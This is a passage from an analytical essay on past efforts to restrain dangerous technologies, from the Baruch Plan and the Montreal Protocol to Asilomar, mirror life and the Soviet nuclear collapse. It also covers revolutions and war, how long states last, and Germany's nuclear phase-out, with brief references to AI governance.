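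Voting was the other obstacle. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account, says that the authority would have decided by majority and that the majority clearly favoured the United States. Gromyko rejected the plan on 24 July. That summer, Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that even delegates who had applauded Baruch's speech privately called the ban on vetoes "unrealistic".

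Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet papers in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union already had a bomb project, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

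The failure is therefore good evidence that rivals will struggle to create a world authority when one of them has the weapon and the other expects to get it soon. We can learn little from it about how such an authority would behave once it existed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons, including that a proposal which locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. But the review notes that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. A shock can make radical change possible, which Bostrom hopes for and Cremer and Kemp fear.

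A libertarian like Caplan would be relieved that the plan failed, because an agency that owned every uranium mine and that no country could veto could have become a world state. A progressive reformer might see a lost chance to take nuclear weapons out of military control. A radical would add that a few officials in two capitals made the decision for everyone else.

### Arms control in small steps

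Governments then spent decades limiting nuclear weapons piece by piece. The table lists some of the main agreements.

| Agreement | In force | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963– | No tests in the air, in space or under water | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970– | Only five members may hold nuclear weapons | Still in force, but four nuclear states are outside it |
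| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | Few defences against missiles | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired |

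These treaties had mixed results. Arsenals doubled during the first two decades of arms control, from roughly 33,000 warheads when the first treaty took effect to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 83% below the peak. The treaties helped by letting each side check that the other was also disarming. But most of the cuts came as the Cold War ended, and better relations may have produced both the cuts and the treaties. After 1991, American money also helped secure Soviet weapons.

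The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the better record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine countries have it. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Cost and American security guarantees also discouraged countries from building bombs, so nobody can say how many would have done so without the treaty.

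None of these agreements removed the chance of an accident, and several accidents came close to causing a war. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five incoming missiles because its satellites had registered reflected sunlight as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

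Gradualists can point out that governments learned from such scares. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban crisis. But in two of these cases, the outcome may have depended on the judgement of one man, whose presence was not the result of any treaty.

The steps have also proved reversible, which Popper would usually count as an advantage. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, the invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal to keep both sides from doing "anything drastic" for six months. By late September, no arms control treaty between the two countries remained in effect,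 and the Kremlin thought talks should already have begun, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. China still resists limits because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

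The long decline in nuclear warheads is ending for those that matter most, the ones available for use. Kristensen and Korda estimate that their number rose by about 130 in 2025, to 9,745, although the world total still falls slightly each year. Of the warheads available for use, 2,100–2,200 are on missiles at high alert, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a summary of the same research.

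Libertarians who fear a world state want countries to keep the right to leave treaties, even though that right allowed the United States to withdraw from two of these. A progressive would stress the role of citizens. Public alarm about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth helped bring about the test ban, and mass protests preceded the arms cuts of the late 1980s.

### The Montreal Protocol

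In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

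The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak to stop CFCs from building up in the atmosphere. It required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. CFCs last for decades, so halving emissions does not halve the amount in the air. Suppose that a year's emissions add 5% to the CFCs already there and that 1% of them break down. The total grows by 4% a year. If emissions halve, it still grows by 1.5%, and only a cut of 80% stops the growth. These numbers are rounded but close to the real ones at the time.

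What made the treaty effective was a ratchet, a procedure for tightening it repeatedly:

1. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence and the available substitutes at least every four years.
2. Members can then tighten the limits on any chemical already on the list. If they cannot agree unanimously, a large majority can decide, and the new limit binds everyone without another round of ratification.
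3. To add a new chemical, they adopt an amendment, which each country must ratify separately.

In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992, rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996, while poorer countries had until 2010. The Soviet Union had rejected majority rule over atomic energy but accepted it in the protocol, which covered a short list of chemicals and allowed members to withdraw. In practice, members have relied on consensus.

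The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it costly for countries to stay out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell to them. An outsider loses little when few countries belong, but most of its market as more join. Barrett and Dannenberg built the same incentive into their tipping game. The treaty also took effect only after countries that used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so no early member had to act alone. From 1990, a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs. *MOP38*, in the Tehran Times, reported that members agreed in November 2026 to refill the fund for 2027–2029.

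Substitutes mattered at least as much. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1988 to stop making them, and it was well placed to sell replacements. Some of these, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, members tightened the treaty through the Kigali Amendment to cover hydrofluorocarbons, addressing a problem that replacing CFCs had created.

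Cheating has also been easy to detect, because CFCs mix into the air, where monitoring stations can measure them. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and it stopped within a few years.

Since about 2000, the level of ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

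A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole's ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, 27% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. The hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles, and NASA's Paul Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The same scientists now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

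One reason for the later date may be a gap in the treaty. It exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up to make other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that emissions from these chemicals are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The delay could reach a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which also mentions space debris as a cause. The treaty's members could close the gap but so far have not.

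A progressive would read this as a success for public power, because governments overruled an industry that denied the harm, and rich countries helped poor ones pay. Libertarians can accept much of the story, since CFC makers were harming people who had not consented, and private firms invented the substitutes. Some would also suspect DuPont of welcoming a ban that removed its cheaper competitors. Both readings fit the facts, since DuPont resisted regulation until it had something to gain from it.

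### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to pause experiments that gave bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. They could not enforce this, but as far as anyone knows researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed more dangerous. For some work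 scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored them. As years of experiments passed without harm, the agency relaxed the rules in steps from 1978. By 1982, Americans with diabetes could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

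Recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic, but this does not show that the precautions worked, because the danger may always have been small. Many biologists, including some who signed the letter, later thought it had been. Asilomar does show that a moratorium can end, although critics of a pause often fear that it will become permanent. This one lasted about seven months, and the rules that followed grew looser as evidence came in.

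Asilomar appeals to libertarians because specialists restrained themselves and Congress never passed a law. Progressives object that the scientists decided for everyone and set aside deliberate misuse. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers them a better model. In 1976 it halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied whether to allow them. The panel let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards, which is some evidence that ordinary citizens won't always forbid what they do not understand.

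### Mirror life

A newer effort aims to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of life's molecules could take either of two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove, but living things almost always use only one. Proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, for example, and DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect it.

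Some biologists once hoped to make a mirror bacterium, partly because it could mass-produce mirror molecules, which last longer in the body, for use in drugs. Their enthusiasm faded as they talked to people in other fields, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Optimists had expected a mirror bacterium to starve because most food has the wrong handedness. But Deepa Agashe, who studies bacterial evolution, raised the case of photosynthetic bacteria, which need only light and simple nutrients that have no mirror form.

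On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to the creation of mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several had once had the long-term goal of creating mirror organisms, and that they judged making one to be at least a decade away. They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

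Funders and international bodies responded quickly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at mirror organisms, and a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells, ECOticias reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, then adding government rules, much as happened after 1974. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from making mirror life, arguing that mistakes might be impossible to correct. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), from kz24.news, describes the plan and also reports the doubts of British scientific advisers, who said a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules might make it harder to detect but also worse at infecting ordinary cells.

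No law yet forbids work on mirror bacteria worldwide, and it is not entirely clear how well the voluntary halt is holding. The scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Yet WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards them. The two sources may differ over what counts as trying. Researchers who build mirror enzymes for medicine also produce some of the parts a mirror cell would need, and the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make one is growing, as BBC Science Focus reports.

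Mirror life does not fit easily into Thierer's list of harms that justify precaution, because its harm is neither immediate nor clearly probable. By the time it was both, a ban might be too late. Wildavsky's test fits better, because people have a fairly specific prediction of the harm and know how to prevent it. Libertarians may also like that private foundations acted first. A progressive would reply that a foundation can withhold its own money but cannot stop a drug company from funding the work, so a law is necessary.

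### Which conditions went with success

Four conditions seem to have made restraint easier. The entries below are rough judgements.

| | Few actors | Visible violations | Cheap substitute | Early timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Yes, by design | No | One side already had bombs | Failed |
| Nuclear arms limits | Yes | Mostly | No | No | Large cuts, now without a treaty |
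| Montreal Protocol | Few producers, many users | Yes | Yes | Late, but before the worst damage | Ozone recovering |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | Yes, weakened bacteria | Yes | No known disaster |
| Mirror life | Yes, for now | Poorly | Partly, other ways to make mirror molecules | Yes | None made so far |

Restraint seems notably easier when people have a cheap substitute for what they give up. The Baruch Plan involved few actors and had a clever way to expose cheating, but it offered the Soviet Union nothing that would protect it as well as its own bomb. By contrast, DuPont's customers could keep their food cold without CFCs. Giving up something valuable without a good replacement may also cause new harm. Germany's phase-out of nuclear power raises this concern.

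Visibility matters most when the incentive to cheat is strong. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise for over a decade. A mirror-life laboratory would be about as easy to hide. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) similarly argues that AI weapons, unlike atomic bombs, may be cheap to build and easy to hide.

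Restraint is easier early on, when fewer people have careers or fortunes to protect. But the danger is also harder to prove then, as Collingridge warned. The biologists of 1974 and 2024 could accept that uncertainty because the work they gave up was not yet worth much to them. A company with billions of dollars invested would need much stronger evidence before it stopped.

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of the four conditions from one another or from luck. The Montreal Protocol had nearly everything in its favour, so its success is weak evidence that a similar treaty would work for a technology that armies want.

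### Only survivors write history

A deeper problem with learning from these cases is that only survivors can study them. If 100 worlds all relied on deterrence and gradual arms control, and each had a 1% chance a year of a nuclear war that killed everyone, about 54 would be destroyed in the 77 years after the first Soviet test. Historians in the other 46 could truthfully write that the gradual approach had worked in their world, even though it had failed in most of them.

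How much this should weaken our confidence is disputed. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the yearly risk of such a war was 0.1% or 2%. A world has a 93% chance of lasting 77 years at the lower risk and a 21% chance at the higher one, so by the ordinary rules of probability, survival makes the lower figure about 4.4 times as likely as the higher one. Some philosophers reject this step, arguing that our survival is no evidence at all because nobody could have observed the other outcome. Thomas disagrees. If Thomas is right, the record is reassuring, but it still leaves about a one-in-five chance that the true risk was 2% a year, which is alarming.

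The problem is also smaller for disasters that leave survivors. A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed a great many people, but it would probably have left some alive to record it. The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is therefore real evidence about the chance of one. It is much weaker evidence about rarer events that would leave no survivors, such as the worst outcome with mirror bacteria.

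Near misses can help in estimating the risk of nuclear war, because survivors can count them. If Arkhipov's submarine, the training tape and Petrov's false alarm each had a one-in-ten chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all three was 73%. But nobody can measure those odds, and some incidents probably remain secret.

Historians also choose which cases to study. They remember Asilomar because famous scientists held a conference there, while an idea that one researcher quietly dropped leaves no record. The most radical proposal here, an international atomic authority, was never put into practice, so no one knows whether it would have prevented the arms race, started a war over inspections or become the tyranny that Caplan fears.

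## What state collapse and abrupt abandonment have done

The Soviet Union, which had refused in 1946 to put its uranium mines under a world authority, fell apart in 1991, and the political order behind its huge nuclear arsenal broke down within a few months. Its collapse is the best evidence available on what sudden political change does to dangerous technology.

Researchers have also studied other kinds of upheaval. Political scientists have counted the disputes that revolutionary governments start, other researchers have measured how long states last, and economists have estimated the effects of Germany's exit from nuclear power.

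### The Soviet arsenal without the Soviet Union

On 18 August 1991, senior officials confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday house in Crimea and cut its telephone lines. This also disconnected the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear strike. The defence minister, one of the plotters, had his own briefcase. The coup failed within three days, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

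When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. Several thousand were outside Russia, which made Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, on paper, the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers in the world. All three gave up their weapons, and the last warheads left Belarus for Russia in November 1996.

Soviet nuclear warheads stayed fairly safe because the organisations that looked after them survived the Soviet collapse. Officers in Moscow kept the launch codes, and the military directorate that had stored and moved the warheads continued to do so for Russia. In 1997 a retired Russian general, Alexander Lebed, claimed that dozens of suitcase-sized bombs were missing. The Russian government denied it, and no such bomb has ever been found.

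Uranium and plutonium were much less secure. The Soviet Union had protected them mainly by controlling people. Nuclear scientists lived in closed cities, the secret police watched them, and they had nowhere to sell anything they stole. Many sites therefore had poor fences and worse records. Once the police state weakened and inflation destroyed wages, little else prevented theft.

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a laboratory in Podolsk, took home about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. Nobody noticed because the laboratory's accounts allowed for some loss in processing, and the police caught him only by chance. The next year a naval officer broke into a fuel store near Murmansk and stole about 4 kg of enriched uranium. The investigator said that Russians probably guarded potatoes better. Neither thief had the 25 kg of highly enriched uranium that the International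 Atomic Energy Agency considers enough for a bomb.

These thefts pose a problem for proposals, like Bostrom's, to protect the world mainly through surveillance. Surveillance works only as long as the state running it does, and a government that relies on it may neglect the locks and inventories that would still work if the state fell.

The scientists were a danger too, because they could take their knowledge abroad. Many went unpaid for months, and in 1996 the director of one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories shot himself, apparently in despair over his staff's unpaid wages. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists, and about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria.

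At least one group of buyers resembled Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited thousands of followers in Russia in the early 1990s and bought a military helicopter there. A senior member's notebook contained a question about the price of a nuclear warhead. The cult never obtained one, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve gas it had made itself.

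### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had also built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of the convention it signed in 1972. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which was founded within the next two years and claimed to make vaccines and other medicines. At its height it employed about 30,000 people, who developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons and tried to make some strains resistant to antibiotics. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year.

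Western governments knew very little of this until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Then the political upheaval opened up much more:

- In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and banned it. He also conceded that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.
- Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States the same year and described the programme from the inside.
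- Kazakhstan had no wish to keep the Stepnogorsk plant, and American money later paid to dismantle it.

However, Pasechnik left while the Soviet state was still standing, so the collapse was only partly responsible for exposing the programme. The collapse also opened only part of it. The army survived, and its laboratories in Russia never admitted foreign inspectors. Talks about visits had stalled by the mid-1990s.

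### Nunn–Lugar

The United States responded to the danger by paying its former enemy to disarm. Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar in November 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, the resulting programme began as an emergency response with $400m from the defence budget and grew to more than $1bn a year across three government departments.

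The table uses figures from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). The first column of numbers gives the stock in about 1994.

| | Stock in about 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
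| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes | 194 | 194 |

A "deactivated" warhead has been removed from its missile, but not necessarily destroyed. Russia dismantled its warheads itself, without American inspectors present.

The programme also improved security at 24 warhead storage sites and paid for more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer places. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency says the programme found civilian work for over 22,000 former weapons scientists. This seems to have helped, because Ball and Gerber found that scientists with Western grants were less willing to consider working for hostile states.

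Some of the gains came from separate deals. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for two dozen bombs, out of a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan. Russia also agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons and sell it as reactor fuel. By the usual measure, that uranium was enough for 20,000 bombs, and for years the fuel made from it generated about a tenth of America's electricity.

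Nunn–Lugar cost a little over $10bn in its first 25 years, about a thousandth of what governments have spent on nuclear arms. It may have been the best value in the history of arms control, though nobody can say how much of the disarmament would have happened without it. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty already required many of the missile cuts, and Russia could not have afforded to keep all its old submarines.

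A few months of upheaval therefore made theft easier, but also allowed disarmament on a scale that decades of negotiation had not achieved. The disarmament depended on some luck. The Soviet Union broke up with little fighting between its largest republics, the new governments wanted Western money, and a rich, stable country had a strong reason to pay. If the United States had collapsed as well, there would have been no Nunn–Lugar programme. A general breakdown is therefore less likely to end dangerous technology than some people hope, because no outside country would be left to help.

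The goodwill didn't last either. In 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia let the main Nunn–Lugar agreement lapse in 2013, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The next country asked to give up its nuclear weapons will probably want a better guarantee.

Later collapses were messier. The American Security Project compares the Soviet case with concerns over chemical weapons in Syria, and in Libya after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi. Libya's remaining mustard gas stayed in place until specialists destroyed it, but looters emptied the conventional arsenals, and some of the guns fuelled a war in Mali. In Albania, the post-communist government discovered a chemical weapons stockpile and asked for American help. It announced in July 2007 that the stockpile had been destroyed,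 according to the *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*.

### Do revolutions lead to wars?

Upheaval can also raise technological risk by making war more likely, especially if one side has nuclear or biological weapons. Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, gives two reasons to expect this. Leaders of successful revolutions tend to be unusually willing to take risks and used to settling disputes by force. They also tend to remove the courts, parties and rivals that might have restrained them.

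Colgan defines a revolutionary government as one that overthrows or rejects a society's main institutions and so transforms its social, political and economic relationships. He identified such governments from 1945 to 2001 and matched them with records that distinguish the aggressor from the defender in militarised disputes. These disputes include threats and shows of force as well as wars.

The largest effect Colgan found involves oil. States that earned at least 10% of their national income from net oil exports started disputes at a rate 94% higher than other states. But oil made little or no difference without a revolutionary government. States with both oil income at that level and a revolutionary government were more than three times as likely as others to start a dispute. Colgan thinks oil money lets a leader buy support at home and survive a failed war, as Saddam Hussein did twice.

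Only a few countries have had both oil wealth and a revolutionary government, so Iraq, Iran and Libya probably have a large influence on Colgan's result. Revolutions may also be more common in regions where wars are likely for other reasons. Colgan looked for evidence that oil wealth itself produces revolutionary governments and found none.

Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, found that revolutions were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict when they ended in one-man rule, without institutions able to punish the leader, than when they ended in other forms of government. Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, separate the effect of the revolution itself, which upsets relations with other states and creates uncertainty, from the effect of the new leader's time in office. If the leader's time in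 office is important, the danger may last for decades after the unrest ends.

To illustrate a threefold increase, suppose hypothetically that a nuclear-armed state starts one dispute every five years and that one in 1,000 of these ends in nuclear war. The chance of nuclear war over 20 years is about 0.4%, and tripling the number of disputes raises it to about 1.2%. The growth models could not predict how a new political order would change the hazard rate. Colgan's work suggests that a revolution would usually raise the part of that rate that comes from war, unless it left strong limits on the new rulers.

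Almost no nuclear-armed states have had revolutions, so this is hard to check, and the two nearest cases support opposite conclusions. Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution threw China into turmoil less than two years after its first nuclear test, and in 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards, raising fears of nuclear war. Russia under Yeltsin, by contrast, became easier for its old enemies to deal with.

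### States do not last

The record of past states gives little support to the idea that the present order will continue unless somebody breaks it, though advocates of stability sometimes write as if it will.

Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and his colleagues, including Kemp, studied states with a method that researchers normally use to study death in ageing people. For each age, they compared the number of states that had lasted that long with the number that ended soon afterwards. In both of their databases, one of 324 premodern states and one of 291, the risk of ending rose for two centuries and then stayed high, as Kemp describes, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). An earlier, smaller study of 42 empires had found that the risk did not change with age.

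Researchers suspect that older states recover more slowly from shocks. The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, for example, went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, said that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal dynamics (Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023)).

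An average lifespan of about 200 years for a state corresponds to a constant 0.5% risk of ending each year. If each of today's nine nuclear-armed states faced that risk independently, the chance that all nine would survive the next century would be 0.995^900, or about 1%. Plutonium-239, which is used in bombs, has a half-life of 24,000 years, about 120 times the average lifespan of a state.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the end of a state may be fairly mild. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that the larger database counts anything from complete collapse to a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, including Rome's change from republic to empire. The dates are those most historians accept, and Kemp wants future versions to separate real collapses from changes of ruler. The Soviet Union's warheads stayed under guard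 even though the state ended by any definition.

The evidence that states become more fragile with age is thin. If they do, replacing an old order with a new one might make society safer for a while, which would be a serious argument for disruption. But historians are less likely to record a state that failed after five years than one that lasted 100, so the early years may look safer than they were. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African governments, found a different pattern in some countries, where the risk of failure was high at first, then roughly constant, then rose again. Where that pattern holds, a new government that took over nuclear or biological laboratories would be responsible for them while its own risk of failure was high.

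Scheffer doubts that modern societies are immune to whatever brought down earlier ones. However, according to the University of Exeter, some past societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. That is closest to the reform Popper wanted, although his reformers would have moved more slowly, and it supports neither rigid stability nor revolution.

### Germany leaves nuclear power

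Germany abandoned nuclear power while its political order stayed the same. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The German government, which had extended the lives of its reactors months earlier, closed eight of the 17 almost at once and scheduled the rest for closure. The last three shut in April 2023.

Economists treat this as a natural experiment because the cause came from outside. The accident didn't change German reactors, German demand for electricity or the price of coal. But there was no second Germany that kept its reactors, so Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, had to construct one:

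1. They collected hourly data on power stations, prices and emissions from 2010 to 2019.
2. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each station would produce, given demand, fuel prices, the supply of wind and solar power, and the limits of the grid.
3. They ran the model twice, once with the closures and once with the reactors still operating.
4. They treated the difference between the two as the effect of the phase-out, and put a price on the extra pollution and fuel.

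Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the model allowed for faster growth in renewables. This cost €3bn–8bn a year, mostly because people breathed more polluted air and some died early. A 2019 draft of the paper estimated a cost of about $12bn and roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year. The published cost is lower, so the draft's death toll may also be too high, but the toll is still likely to be in the hundreds.

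When Japan replaced nuclear power with imported fuel, electricity became more expensive and people used less of it. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that more people died in very cold weather as a result.

Closing the German reactors also reduced the risk of a nuclear disaster, but Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the benefits to exceed the costs. A rough calculation supports them. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents with very large releases of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one every 7,000 reactor-years. Ten German reactors had closed by the end of 2017. At that rate, closing them prevented one accident every 700 years on average. For the closures to be worth €3bn–8bn a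 year, each accident prevented would have to cost between €2.1tn and €5.6tn, whereas Fukushima has cost roughly €200bn.

An accident near a large German city could be far worse than Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the radiation out to sea. Still, the damage would have to reach between half and well over all of Germany's annual output to justify the phase-out. People may also reasonably care more about a disaster that empties one region than about the same number of deaths scattered across a country. The phase-out also reduced nuclear waste. In *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), one of the study's three economists concedes that these benefits are hard to measure. He reports that 81% of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey, and suspects this is partly because a nuclear accident is easy to picture, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

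The study compares closing the reactors with keeping them, not a fast closure with a slow one, so it cannot show that abruptness itself did the damage. Much of the harm came from closing the reactors before the coal plants. If Germany had closed its coal plants first and then its reactors, even quickly, far fewer people would have died from air pollution. Having a good substitute also mattered a great deal in the cases of deliberate restraint.

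### Disasters larger than any on record

Germany's risk of a nuclear accident is hard to estimate because severe accidents are so rare. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* contrasts this with fires, hurricanes and epidemics, where plentiful records let researchers work out how losses are distributed. Nuclear engineers have had to imagine possible accidents and estimate the odds of each step, which works only for accidents they think of.

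Past averages can be badly wrong when the largest losses matter most. The table describes a hypothetical technology for which a disaster that causes ten times the losses is only five times as rare.

| Cost of the disaster | Chance per year | Average loss per year | Chance of none in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10bn | 1 in 100 | €0.1bn | 61% |
| €100bn | 1 in 500 | €0.2bn | 90% |
| €1tn | 1 in 2,500 | €0.4bn | 98% |

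The two larger kinds of disaster make up six sevenths of the average loss, yet most 50-year records would contain neither. An economist who relied on such a record would greatly underestimate the danger, no matter how good the data on the smaller accidents were.

The Soviet collapse is weak evidence for the same reason. Only one nuclear superpower has fallen apart, and no stolen warhead went off. Even if such a collapse had a 90% chance of ending in nuclear terrorism, there would still be a 10% chance of seeing what happened in the 1990s. To be 95% confident that the true chance was below 1%, we would need about 300 similar collapses with no nuclear terrorism.

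Researchers can learn more from the steps that lead to a disaster than from its absence. An attack with stolen uranium requires a theft, a buyer, enough material and someone able to build the bomb. The 1990s showed that uranium was easy to steal. It is less clear how easy it was to sell, because most of the thieves the police caught were amateurs who had not found a buyer. Either there were few buyers, or the police missed the skilled thieves.

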